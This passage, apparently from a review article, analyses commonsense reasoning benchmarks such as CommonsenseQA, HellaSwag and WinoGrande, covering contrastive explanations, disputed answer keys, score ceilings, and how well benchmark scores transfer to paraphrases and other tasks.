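Raters examined some of the contrastive explanations that accompanied a change from a wrong answer to a right one, and judged only 43% of them factually correct on WinoGrande and 39% on PIQA. They still found these explanations helpful more often than self-talk (43% against 23% on WinoGrande, and 33% against 28% on PIQA).

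On CommonsenseQA, the method made almost no difference. Paranjape and colleagues split each five-option question into ten pairs, generated contrasts for every pair and chose the answer by a vote across the pairs. Without fine-tuning, accuracy was 38.1% with the method and 37.2% for the model alone, a difference well within the range of chance on a test of this size. The researchers had developed the sentence patterns on WinoGrande and PIQA, which may be one reason for the weak result.

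### Does CPACE show that contrast works?

CPACE scored 87.4% on CommonsenseQA's hidden test set, the highest single-model score of any system that writes out the differences between the answer options. KEAR scored 86.1%. The gap is about 15 questions out of 1,140, too few to establish that CPACE is better.

Like KEAR, CPACE looks up facts in ConceptNet and definitions in a dictionary. It gives them to BART with a prompt to explain how the options differ. An encoder then uses BART's explanation to choose an answer. Chen and colleagues tested the parts separately on the development set.

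| Added text | ALBERT | DeBERTaV3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 84.6% |
| Facts and definitions | 84.2% | 85.1% |
| Generated explanations | 85.2% | 87.9% |
| All of the above | 88.4% | 91.7% |
| Explanations written by people | 96.9% | 97.1% |

DeBERTaV3 scored 2.8 points higher with explanations than with the facts and definitions they drew on. This gap may overstate the value of explanations, because facts and definitions added only 0.5 points here, while ConceptNet alone raised the same encoder to 86.7% in the experiments with KEAR. The explanations beat that figure by only 1.2 points. ALBERT's large gains are also hard to trust, since Xu and colleagues measured 81.2% for the same model without any added text.

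A test of BART's input provides somewhat better evidence that comparing the options helps. With ALBERT as the encoder, asking BART for the differences raised accuracy from 78.3% to 82.4%. But when BART already had the facts and definitions, adding this prompt and a list of the main concepts raised accuracy only from 83.5% to 85.2%.

The larger problem is that BART's training data included human-written explanations of why the key is right and why each distractor is wrong for all 9,741 of CommonsenseQA's training questions. BART could learn from them how to answer the questions, as well as how to describe differences. When Chen and colleagues gave the encoder the human explanations for the development questions, accuracy rose to about 97%, probably because such explanations almost state the answer.

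BART's own explanations can do the same. For a question about where you can find a magazine, the options are doctor, bookstore, market, train station and mortuary. BART generated the claims that magazines are found in a bookstore, that a market doesn't have them and that a train station has no printed works. The last two claims are false, but they lead the encoder to the correct answer. The explanation is more a judgement of each option than a comparison of the five. CPACE therefore combines contrast with added knowledge, extra human-written training data and a second model's prediction of the answer, so its score doesn't measure the effect of contrast alone.

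### Reasoning without a required comparison

If written comparison helps, the reason might simply be that writing anything relevant before answering helps. *STaR* (2022) describes a way to train a model on its own reasoning, with no requirement to compare the options:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, then have it write out its reasoning and answer many training questions.
2. Keep the reasoning that led to right answers.
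3. For each question it got wrong, give the model the right answer and have it write reasoning that leads there.
4. Fine-tune the model on the reasoning from steps 2 and 3, and repeat.

According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), this improved results on CommonsenseQA and school mathematics problems about as much as fine-tuning a model 30 times larger. Quiet-STaR, also covered in the survey, trains a model to generate short thoughts while it predicts ordinary web text. It raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, an open model, on CommonsenseQA from 36.3% to 47.2% without training on the test's questions.

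Quiet-STaR's gain of 10.9 points is far larger than the 0.9 points that Paranjape and colleagues got from explicit contrasts, though the models and methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Reasoning can help without an instruction to compare. That reasoning may still include unprompted comparisons, so the result doesn't show that comparison is useless. Both scores are also far below the plateau, where the remaining errors may be of a different kind.

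On multiple-choice tests, STaR can train a model on bad reasoning that reached the right answer by a lucky guess. *STaR* reports that this causes many poor explanations when there are only two options, as in PIQA and WinoGrande, and lucky guesses are rarer with five options.

### One at a time, in pairs or as a list

Language models can also rate how plausible an answer is, and the rating may depend on what else is in the prompt. *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compares three methods. In pointwise scoring, a model rates each wrong answer in a separate prompt. In pairwise scoring, the model compares two wrong answers at a time, and a statistical model converts these comparisons into scores. In listwise scoring, the model writes and rates all the wrong answers in a single prompt.

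They used the ratings to predict how hard a question is, on the theory that a question is harder if many wrong answers seem equally plausible. For each of four datasets, they split 250 questions into an easier and a harder half and tested ten language models on both. The table shows the gap between the models' average accuracy on the two halves, divided by the standard deviation across models. A larger number means the ratings predicted difficulty better.

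| Dataset | Pointwise | Pairwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.00 | 1.11 | 1.43 |
| QASC | 0.62 | 0.37 | 1.20 |
| Natural Questions | 1.10 | 0.78 | 1.15 |
| TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Listwise scoring did best on all four, perhaps because a model keeps to one scale more easily when it rates all the answers together. But pairwise scoring, the most explicit form of comparison, did worse than pointwise scoring on three of the four, so comparison alone doesn't explain why listwise scoring did best. The results are only indirect evidence about test scores, because Mozafari and colleagues measured how well the ratings predict difficulty, not how often a model picks the right answer.

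The list also takes only one prompt to score n answers, while pointwise scoring takes n and pairwise scoring takes a number that grows with n². This is a practical reason to prefer the list even if its ratings were no better.

### When is comparison worth the trouble?

Comparing the answer options probably adds about one point or less to a fine-tuned model's score. In the ablations, joint reading added 0.3 to 1.0 points, and written contrasts beat self-talk by about the same amount. CPACE's explanations added 2.8 points, but that is probably an upper limit because they contain more than comparisons. Better pretraining and KEAR's added text both brought much larger gains. However, none of the joint-reading ablations used an encoder as strong as DeBERTaV3, so comparison could have a larger effect near the plateau.

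Comparing the answer options seems to help most when they differ in one small detail, as in PIQA, and when the model has not been trained on the benchmark. Fine-tuning may reduce the benefit because it teaches the model to score each option separately on a common scale.

Comparing the answer options can't supply a missing fact. One PIQA question is about how to discourage house flies, and DeBERTa chose lavender plants over the recorded answer, basil. Comparing them shows that the choice is between two plants, but not which one flies avoid.

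Comparison also can't separate options that are equally good. Ghosal and colleagues give two examples from CommonsenseQA. In one, the question is what a seemingly fragile thin film actually was. DeBERTa chose "unbreakable", but the keyed answer is "indestructible". In the other, the question is what always helping at a senior center brought a woman. DeBERTa chose "satisfaction", but the keyed answer is "happiness". A careful person who compared these options could easily give the same answers as DeBERTa.

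## How far do wrong or disputed answer keys limit the score?

Everyday questions often have several defensible answers, because answers fit to varying degrees. One CommonsenseQA question asks what someone must do before they shop. The keyed answer is "get money", but the options also include "have money" and "bring cash", and most shoppers could defend any of the three. The answer key marks one option as right and the rest as wrong, even if only a few more people would choose it than the next most popular option.

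CommonsenseQA's own check, which required only one of two checkers to choose the key, let many such questions through. If a share p of people would choose the key, and the two checkers answer independently, the question survives with probability

1 − (1 − p)²

If 90% of people would choose a question's keyed answer, the question survives 99% of the time. If half would choose it, the question still survives 75% of the time, and if 30% would, about half the time.

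### Rating each option on its own

In an experiment with 250 questions from CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, people rated how plausible each option was by itself. For more than a fifth of the questions, the option with the highest average rating was not the answer marked correct. Many of these questions were ambiguous or had options that didn't fit them. Large language models scored poorly on these questions, and their scores varied widely. People also chose the best answer with all the options in view, and they disagreed more often when the two highest-rated options had similar ratings.

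A mismatch doesn't prove that the key is wrong. If two options have nearly the same average, replacing a few raters could reverse their order. Some keys are also better only when the options are compared. For example, "own home" is a very plausible place for a toy car, and someone might prefer "child's room" only after seeing both.

The raters judged each option alone, much as an independent scorer does. If their highest-rated option counts as their answer, they would have scored below 80%. In published results, people who could see all the options scored 88.9% on CommonsenseQA and 84.4% on Social IQa. Comparing the options may therefore help people more than it helps fine-tuned models, although the published scores come from different people and questions.

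### How often do people disagree?

Most benchmarks are published without the individual judgements behind their answer keys. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (2024) reports new judgements for two tests. One is ComVE, in which a model picks the more plausible of two similar sentences, such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple". On Mechanical Turk, 244 workers judged 2,000 of these sentences one at a time, and each sentence was judged by five workers.

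| Workers' votes | Sentences | Share | Expected if each worker slips 9% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1,249 | 62.5% | 62% |
| 4 to 1 | 497 | 24.9% | 31% |
| 3 to 2 | 254 | 12.7% | 7% |

The last column shows what careless mistakes alone would produce. A slip rate of 9% reproduces the observed number of unanimous votes but only about half of the 3-to-2 votes. Some sentences must therefore divide people more than others. The figures still overstate how many of ComVE's keys are in dispute, because the workers didn't see the sentences in pairs. Two people may disagree about whether a sentence is plausible and still agree that it is more plausible than its partner.

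The other test, TG-CSR, has questions about four situations, including a camping trip. Six people, three of them PhD students and three of them researchers on the study, judged statements such as "It takes 1 h to set up a small tent". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the noise audit uses two main measures:

- level noise: the standard deviation of the six people's average labels
- pattern noise: the standard deviation, across statements, of the standard deviation of each statement's labels

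For the camping statements, level noise was 0.02 and pattern noise was 0.22. The six people said "true" about equally often, but they agreed on some statements and disagreed on others. Pattern noise is an imperfect measure of disagreement, since it would be zero if every statement divided people equally.

The study also scored each person against the majority view of the other five. Accuracy was typically above 85%, with a margin of error of three to five points. The noise audit rightly warns that a gap of that size between two systems may not mean that one is better. It treats the margin as a sign of disagreement, but most of the margin comes from the number of questions. Anyone who scores 85% on 300 questions has a margin of about four points, even if every key is beyond dispute.

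Disagreement also affects model scores. The study tested ChatGPT on 100 ComVE sentences from each row of the table and estimated that label noise can change its measured performance by more than 4%.

### Faulty questions in CommonsenseQA

Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *VarBench*, list 29 faulty questions from CommonsenseQA's development set, or 2.4% of the 1,221. They noticed these while writing new answer options for the dataset, so the list is probably incomplete. The faults are of several kinds:

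- **Duplicate options.** After a patient recovers from a disease, the doctor calls the patient "healthy", which appears both as the key and as a distractor. The question about the fragile thin film has the same fault, with "indestructible" listed twice.
- **Options that mean the same.** One question asks what God will never do according to religion. The key is "judge people", and a distractor is "judge men".
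- **A wrong key.** The key to what you need to wear when hiking is "shin splints", which are an injury.
- **Garbled wording.** One question asks, "What does a person with a what likely do?" The first "what" should probably be "watch", since the key is "know what time".

In about ten of the 29, a distractor means much the same as the key. Many of the other faults are harmless. A misspelt question about a briefcase going through an X-ray machine still clearly points to "airport". "Shin splints" is a bad answer because people can't wear them, but the same is true of the other options: a cast iron stomach, physical exertion, adventure and fatigue.

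The list also contains at least one question whose key is correct. It asks what Kramer's self-referential book might be about, and the key is "coffee table". Qian and colleagues see no clear connection, but Kramer, a character in the television comedy *Seinfeld*, writes a coffee table book about coffee tables. The question tests knowledge of television more than common sense.

Wrong labels are common in other kinds of test too. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong, on average, across ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels and people then checked them. Only 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, so the number of flagged answer keys can be a poor guide to the number of wrong ones.

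The new answer options from Qian and colleagues offer a rough test of how much disputed keys matter. A language model proposed alternatives for the right and wrong answers, and experts checked that each was correctly labelled as right or wrong. If disputed keys caused most errors, scores should have risen with these options. Instead, the average accuracy of 15 models fell from 73.3% to 69.1%. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the new wrong options may be harder and the models may have seen the original questions in training.

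### Faulty questions in HellaSwag

In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check all 10,042 HellaSwag validation questions.

| Fault, according to Claude | All questions | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key is not the best ending | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Another ending is equally good | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
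| No ending is plausible | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Context is nonsensical | 4.9% | 11.7% | 1.7% |
| Right ending is nonsensical | 1.5% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| At least one wrong ending is nonsensical | 84.5% | 71.1% | 90.9% |
| Context is ungrammatical | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| Right ending is ungrammatical | 6.1% | 11.7% | 3.4% |
| At least one wrong ending is ungrammatical | 39.4% | 43.5% | 37.5% |

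The old GPT model wrote only HellaSwag's wrong endings, not the ungrammatical caption contexts that Chizhov and colleagues blame on it. These contexts usually break off mid-sentence, after a word such as "He", which may be what Claude objected to.

The share of faulty questions depends heavily on what counts as a fault. Claude rated only 4.9% of the questions as high quality. An earlier blog post cited by Chizhov and colleagues found errors in 36% of a sample of 300 questions. But a typing error in the context rarely changes which ending is best, and a nonsensical wrong ending makes a question easier. The first three rows of the table matter most for the limit on scores.

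Even those rows are uncertain. Claude was shown the key when it judged each question, which may have made its labels more likely to match the key. In a later version of the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did the labelling, also with the key in view. Its labels differed from the key in 1.1% of questions and marked several endings as correct in 8.0%, well under half of Claude's figures.

Two people also labelled 100 of the questions. They chose the same best ending in 86 of them, and Gemini agreed with one person on 89 and with the other on 95. But the two people's lists of other endings that fit equally well overlapped by only 7%. This figure may be too low, because Chizhov and colleagues don't explain how they counted questions for which neither person listed anything. They left these judgements out of the rest of their analysis because they considered them too subjective. The limit depends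 heavily on how many questions have several right answers, and people seem to disagree about which questions those are.

All the models scored higher when Chizhov and colleagues also accepted the endings that Claude had called equally good, but this was inevitable because accepting more answers can't lower a score. GoldenSwag, their cleaned selection of HellaSwag questions, is slightly more informative. Larger models scored higher on it than on HellaSwag, as they should if faulty questions had held them back. Smaller models scored lower, probably because GoldenSwag also leaves out questions that at least seven of ten models had answered correctly without the context.

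### Calculating the limit

Suppose that a share q of a test's keys is disputed. A sound reasoner, who knows a lot about the world but nothing about how the dataset was made, matches each disputed key with probability r. The reasoner gets all the other questions right, which make up a share 1 − q of the test, and gains another qr from the disputed ones. The expected best score is therefore

1 − q + qr

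As an illustration, if q is 0.2 and r is 0.5, the limit is 1 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9, or 90%.

The chance r that an ideal answerer matches the key on a faulty question depends on the fault. It is about 0.5 if two options are equally good and about 0.33 if three are. It is 0 if the key is plainly wrong and another option is right, and 1 if the fault is a harmless misspelling. When a test has several kinds of fault, each lowers the score limit by q(1 − r), where q is the share of questions with that fault.

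The next table applies the formula to the measured rates. It assumes that r is 0 for wrong keys and 0.5 for all other disputes, and that no question has both faults.

| Test and source of the rate | Wrong keys | Other disputed keys | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, list by Qian and colleagues | – | 2.4% | 99% |
| CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, ratings of single options | – | about 20% | 90% |
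| ComVE, sentences with 3-to-2 votes | – | 12.7% | 94% |
| HellaSwag, Claude's labels | 3.7% | 21.1% | 86% |
| HellaSwag, Gemini's labels | 1.1% | 8.0% | 95% |

Wrong or disputed answer keys could limit scores on CommonsenseQA to anywhere from 90% to 99%. Without added knowledge, DeBERTaV3-large got 15.4% of the development questions wrong. Disputed keys would account for about 10 of those percentage points if the limit is 90%, but only about one if it is 99%.

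Wrong or disputed answer keys are unlikely to explain the whole plateau at 81% to 85%. With 20% of keys in dispute, the limit falls to 85% only if a sound reasoner matches just one disputed key in four (r = 0.25), as if each of those questions had four equally good answers. Most disputes seem to be between two or three options, so the limit is probably higher.

### Scores above the limit

A fine-tuned model can score above this limit because, unlike the sound reasoner, it has seen training questions that show which of two good answers the writers tend to prefer. In CommonsenseQA, this is often the more specific one. If a model uses these preferences to answer 80% of the disputed questions correctly, r rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the limit in the illustration rises from 90% to 96%.

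KEAR may have benefited in this way. Suppose that 20% of the keys in CommonsenseQA's test set are disputed and that KEAR answered 95% of the other questions correctly. The undisputed questions would then contribute 76 points to its score of 89.4%. To get the other 13.4 points, KEAR would have to match 67% of the disputed keys, more than the 50% expected from guessing between two good options. KEAR also looks up training questions, which could help it match the writers' preferences.

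A score above the limit is therefore a warning sign, and luck is unlikely to explain a large excess. On 1,221 questions, with q at 0.2 and r at 0.5, lucky guesses on the disputed questions would seldom add more than 1.3 points. A score of 93% would need another explanation, such as learned preferences, artefacts in the options, test questions in the training data or an estimate of the limit that is too low.

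On HellaSwag, Qwen2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 92% when it saw all four endings together, six points above the limit based on Claude's labels. That limit may be too low because Claude found too many equally good endings, but there is also evidence that models match faulty keys more often than they should. On questions where Gemini marked the key's ending as illogical in its context, the two 32-billion-parameter models that Chizhov and colleagues tested still chose that ending 59% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the scoring method.

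Some of these keys were probably fine. When Chizhov and colleagues checked samples of the rarer faults, at least 60% of Gemini's labels were correct. Even if 40% of the supposedly illogical keys were fine, and the models got 90% of those right, they would still have chosen the truly illogical keys about 40% to 65% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

One reason may be that the models could often identify the key without the context. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the context and kept only the endings, along with any opening words such as "He", an average of 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. The results were similar when they replaced the context with the filler text "Lorem ipsum".

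| Model and scoring method | Same answer | Same and right | Same and wrong | Right only with context | Right only without context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, endings scored separately | 69% | 43% | 26% | 19% | 4% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion, endings scored separately | 74% | 64% | 9% | 23% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion, endings shown together | 70% | 67% | 3% | 25% | 3% |
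| OLMo 2, 32 billion, endings shown together | 50% | 45% | 5% | 41% | 5% |

Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the question plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases. That is too strong, because a model may use the context and still choose the ending that looks best without it. Context corrected many more answers than it spoiled. They also argue that memorised test questions can't be the main reason for the unchanged answers, since many of these were wrong. This argument is stronger for the small models than for Qwen2.5, which rarely gave the same wrong answer twice.

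These results suggest that a model could beat the limit on HellaSwag by recognising which ending a person wrote. When two endings fit the context equally well, such a model can pick the key every time, while a sound reasoner has to guess.

On CommonsenseQA, the options alone don't give the key away, so a model that matches disputed keys is more likely to have learned the question writers' preferences. Researchers could check this by testing the same model on disputed and undisputed questions before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning mainly improved its agreement with the disputed keys, the model would have learned the writers' preferences more than new facts about the world. Some of those preferences are useful outside the test. When someone asks where a toy car is, a specific answer usually helps more than a vague one, but a preference for "happiness" over "satisfaction" probably helps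 only with questions by the same writers.

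## Does a high score carry over to other tests?

A model that has learned what one group of writers prefers should lose accuracy on questions by other people, whereas knowledge about rivers or toy cars is just as useful on any test. Researchers can therefore test what a model has learned by trying it on other benchmarks, without having to identify the cues it may be using. Branco and colleagues expect that the more a model relies on cues specific to its training set, the more it will fail on datasets that lack them. Shen and Kejriwal (2023), in *An experimental study measuring the generalization of fine‐tuned language representation models*, set a more lenient standard, under which a model with common sense may lose some accuracy on other benchmarks, but the overall loss shouldn't be excessive, whichever benchmark it was trained on.

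### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

In *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, Kejriwal and Shen (2020) fine-tuned a RoBERTa system separately on each of five benchmarks and tested each version on the development sets of all five. The benchmarks were aNLI, HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa and CycIC, which has short general questions, such as which of an oven, a cargo aircraft, a bicycle, a desk and a bookcase is usually biggest. Kejriwal and Shen changed the format where necessary so that a model trained on one benchmark could be tested on another, but they did not change the content.

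| Trained on | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQa | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 81.9% | 61.1% | 70.2% | 53.1% | 44.2% |
| HellaSwag | 68.1% | 83.5% | 69.9% | 51.5% | 35.1% |
| PIQA | 68.0% | 56.4% | 75.6% | 51.0% | 37.1% |
| Social IQa | 68.8% | 60.4% | 68.7% | 76.9% | 50.8% |
| CycIC | 62.8% | 49.0% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 81.1% |
| Chance level | 50% | 25% | 50% | 33.3% | 20% |

On every test, RoBERTa did best after training on that test's own questions, and all 20 drops are statistically significant. Kejriwal and Shen express each drop as a share of the original accuracy:

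loss = (A_in − A_out) / A_in

Here A_in is the accuracy after training on the same benchmark, and A_out is the accuracy after training on a different one. Training on PIQA instead of HellaSwag lowers accuracy on HellaSwag from 83.5% to 56.4%, a loss of (83.5 − 56.4) / 83.5, or 32%. The losses range from 7% to 57%.

This measure makes drops on two-option tests look small. Even if RoBERTa's score on PIQA fell to chance, the loss would be only 34%. A fairer measure is the share of its lead over chance that the model keeps. That share averages about half, and ranges from 25% (trained on HellaSwag, tested on CycIC) to 79% (trained on aNLI, tested on PIQA). Some of the remaining lead must come from pretraining, but the study doesn't measure how much.

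Kejriwal and Shen attribute the losses to dataset bias after rejecting several other explanations. Difficulty doesn't explain why CycIC had the largest losses, because the model scored between 76% and 84% on all five tests when trained on each test's own questions. The number of options doesn't explain the pattern, since Social IQa, with three options, usually had larger losses than HellaSwag, with four. They had also expected narrow tests to have the largest losses, but PIQA, which covers only physical knowledge, had the smallest.

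However, they did not rule out differences in format. A model trained only to continue passages, as in HellaSwag, may fail on Social IQa because it hasn't learned the task of answering questions about people's motives. CycIC, whose short factual questions look the least like the other tests, had the largest losses both as a training set and as a test. This fits the format explanation as well as it fits dataset bias. Geva and colleagues had largely avoided this problem by changing the writers while keeping the dataset the same.

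Training on a benchmark can occasionally make a model worse at it. One PIQA question is about preparing carrots before cooking with them. The model trained on PIQA chose the answer that said to run them under boiling water, while the four models trained on other benchmarks all chose cold water. Those four all correctly answered 55 of the 449 questions the PIQA model got wrong. That isn't many, since four models guessing at random would all be right on about 28.

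### Changing the question but not the format

In *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models*, Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) slightly changed 30 questions from ProtoQA, in which a model writes its own answers to questions such as "Name a vegetable that people like to steam". The new questions kept the same format and needed the same kind of reasoning, but had different answers. A fine-tuned BART model gave correct answers 54.8% of the time on the original questions and 42.3% on the new ones, and 44.7% of its answers were the same for both.

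The researchers conclude that the model retrieves memorised answers without reasoning. The repeated answers support this, but the drop in accuracy is weaker evidence. The researchers selected original questions that the models answered at least partly correctly, so some decline was likely on any new questions. They also believe the new questions were harder. Accuracy fell by about the same amount, from 43.7% to 30.9%, with a method that leaves BART's parameters unchanged and only adds a few trigger words to the input, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the drop.

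There is also evidence that what models learn from commonsense benchmarks helps them on other tests. In *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) trained T5-large on five commonsense tests before fine-tuning it on a sixth. For comparison, they replaced the first five tests with GLUE, a collection of general language tasks.

| Final test | No earlier training | GLUE first | Five commonsense tests first |
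|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 77.8% | 78.5% | 79.5% |
| CosmosQA | 81.9% | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| HellaSwag | 82.8% | 82.3% | 83.0% |
| PIQA | 80.2% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Social IQa | 73.8% | 74.3% | 75.5% |
| WinoGrande | 77.0% | 77.7% | 78.7% |

Training on the commonsense tests raised the score by 1.4 points on average, while training on GLUE raised it by 0.3. The comparison slightly favours the commonsense tests, because T5's pretraining had already included GLUE. T5 matched its usual CommonsenseQA score with about 5,000 of the dataset's questions instead of 10,000 when it was trained on the other commonsense tests at the same time.

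These gains are consistent with the losses Kejriwal and Shen found. T5 still trained on each test's own questions at the end, so it could learn patterns specific to that test as well as whatever the tests have in common. Some of the gains may also come from artefacts the tests share, or from practice at choosing between options.

### Does the score survive a paraphrase?

*WinoWhat* contains paraphrases of WinoGrande's development questions, with the blank moved to the end of the sentence. For example, the question about Robert and Samuel could become "Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so the one with less time to get ready for school was _". Five language models drafted the paraphrases. The researchers chose the best draft for each question, edited 433 of them by hand and dropped 82 questions because the originals were faulty.

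All the models they tested scored lower on the paraphrases. To test whether memorising the original wording explained the drop, they also paraphrased 100 problems from the Winograd Schema Challenge, many of which appear in training data, and 100 from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are private. The table shows averages for ten models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OPT families, none of them fine-tuned on WinoGrande.

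| Questions | Likely in training data? | Original | Paraphrased | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | many | 81.9% | 58.0% | 23.9 points |
| WinoGrande, development set | few | 68.7% | 59.4% | 9.3 points |
| WinoGrande, test set | probably none | 67.9% | 58.5% | 9.4 points |

The drop on WinoGrande was almost the same for the public and private questions, so memorisation is unlikely to be the main cause. None of the development questions appear in the Pythia models' training data, which is public, but the largest Pythia model's score still fell from 63% to 52%. The training data of the first Llama models included 22 of the questions. The models did not do significantly better on these, although 22 is too few to rule out a modest advantage. Memorisation may well explain the much larger drop on the Winograd Schema Challenge.

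The drop on WinoGrande doesn't prove that models rely on artefacts either, because the scoring method changed along with the wording. For the original questions, the researchers filled the blank with each option and measured the probability the model gave to the rest of the sentence. The paraphrases put the blank at the end, with nothing after it to score, so the researchers measured the probability of the option itself. This may favour a common name over a rare one, whatever the sentence means. *WinoWhat* acknowledges this problem and that some paraphrases sound less natural. A fairer test would paraphrase the sentences without moving the blank.

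In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on paraphrased questions from six benchmarks, including HellaSwag and OpenBookQA. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the answer options and scoring stayed the same. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases. On average, the models changed their answer at least once on 15% to 30% of the questions.

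The ranking of the models hardly changed. Lunardi and colleagues measured the change with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tau was above 0.9 on every benchmark, which means that fewer than one pair of models in twenty swapped places. But the models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, and models with very different scores are unlikely to swap places.

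The HellaSwag results need particular caution. Many of the contexts break off mid-sentence, and GPT-4o mini was instructed to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way". A completed context may no longer fit the original endings, in which case a lower score reflects the altered question rather than the model's ability.

### Do the scores predict performance on other tasks?

A benchmark can have artefacts and still be useful if models that do well on it also do well on other tasks that need common sense. This is called criterion validity. Gevers and Daelemans tested it with 23 models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Pythia, OPT, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, without fine-tuning them on the benchmarks.

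The evaluation paired each of four benchmarks with a revised version: WinoGrande with WinoWhat, HellaSwag with GoldenSwag, Social IQa with a version that leaves out some faulty questions, and PIQA with a paraphrased version. The models were also tested on eight other tasks and on three control tests that need little common sense: BLiMP (grammar), the mathematics and logic parts of MMLU-Redux, and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

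| Task | What a model must work out | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| CEI | what a speaker feels | 31 |
| SARC7 | what kind of sarcasm a remark contains | about 100 |
| False Beliefs | what someone with a mistaken belief thinks | about 192 |
| Indirect Requests | whether a remark is really a request | about 64 |
| Presupposition | what a sentence takes for granted | about 201 |
| Implicature | what a sentence suggests without stating it | about 121 |
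| TimeDial | which time or duration fits a conversation | 60 |
| TRIP | whether a series of physical actions makes sense | about 100 |

Gevers and Daelemans compared the tests with Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two tests rank the models. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, n is the number of models and there are no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

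Suppose one test ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four models move by one place, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A ρ of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

The revised benchmarks mostly ranked the models as the originals did and were no better at predicting scores on the other tasks. WinoWhat ranked the models differently, but its correlation with False Beliefs was only 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original WinoGrande. Noise may be one reason, since all the Pythia and OPT models in *WinoWhat* scored between 52% and 58% on the paraphrases, close enough for chance to affect their order. On the original questions, they ranged from 54% to 69%.

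Even scores on the original benchmarks were poor predictors of performance on most of the eight tasks. The clearest positive correlations were with False Beliefs and TRIP. There were also some with SARC7 when Gevers and Daelemans measured accuracy, but they were less consistent when each answer category was given equal weight. Several correlations with Implicature were negative. On average, a model's rank differed by about six places between a benchmark and a task, not much less than the 7.7 places expected if the two rankings were unrelated. Typically, only about one of the three best models on a benchmark was also among the three best on a task.

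The type of common sense made little difference. Overall, correlations were weaker for matching pairs (Social IQa with social tasks, PIQA with physical ones) than for mismatched pairs, the opposite of what one would expect.

### Common sense or general ability?

A larger or better-trained model tends to do better on everything, so two tests can rank models alike without measuring the same skill. Gevers and Daelemans therefore calculated partial correlations. They predicted each model's rank on a test from its size, family and control scores, then compared the differences between predicted and actual ranks across tests. This shows whether, for instance, models that do better than expected on HellaSwag also tend to do better than expected on TRIP.

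None of these partial correlations remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but this doesn't rule out a link. The estimate for HellaSwag and TRIP was still large, and with 23 models and so many controls, a partial correlation would have to be roughly 0.5 or more to be significant even without the correction.

They also tested whether benchmark scores help predict how an unfamiliar family of models will do. They fitted a formula to five families, used it to predict the sixth family's scores, and repeated this until every family had been left out once (leave-one-family-out testing). They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

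| Task | R² from size and control tests | R² with commonsense scores added |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| TRIP | 0.04 | 0.45 |

The commonsense scores clearly improved predictions for these two tasks, though the gains look slightly larger because the right-hand column shows the best of three combinations of original and revised benchmarks. Predictions for Presupposition also improved, but less. For CEI and SARC7, predictions remained worse than guessing the average.

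Both analyses can be right, because the partial correlations remove all differences between families, while leave-one-family-out testing depends partly on them. Older families such as OPT may do worse than newer ones of the same size on both HellaSwag and TRIP because they are weaker in general. The control tests, GPQA Diamond and college mathematics, should capture this weakness, but they may be so hard that many of the smaller models score near chance. HellaSwag could then predict TRIP because it measures general ability better than the control tests do.

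Gevers and Daelemans tentatively suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP are easier to predict because they resemble the benchmarks. In both tests, a model picks the option that fits a described situation, and TRIP is particularly close to HellaSwag and PIQA. If so, their shared format may explain some of the transfer.

Small task sets add to the uncertainty. CEI has 31 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of nine points, which could hide a real link. But small sets can't explain all the weak results, since Implicature and Presupposition have more questions than TRIP. The models are from 2024 or earlier, have between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and answered without writing out any reasoning first. The results may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026, or for encoders fine-tuned on a benchmark's own questions.

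## How can a test be written with fewer traces?

To leave fewer traces, test builders can change how people write the questions. Each way of doing this targets a particular kind of trace, and most require more work per question. Adversarial filtering, by contrast, can only choose among existing questions, and the revised versions of HellaSwag and WinoGrande predict performance on other tasks no better than the originals do.

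### Borrowing wrong answers

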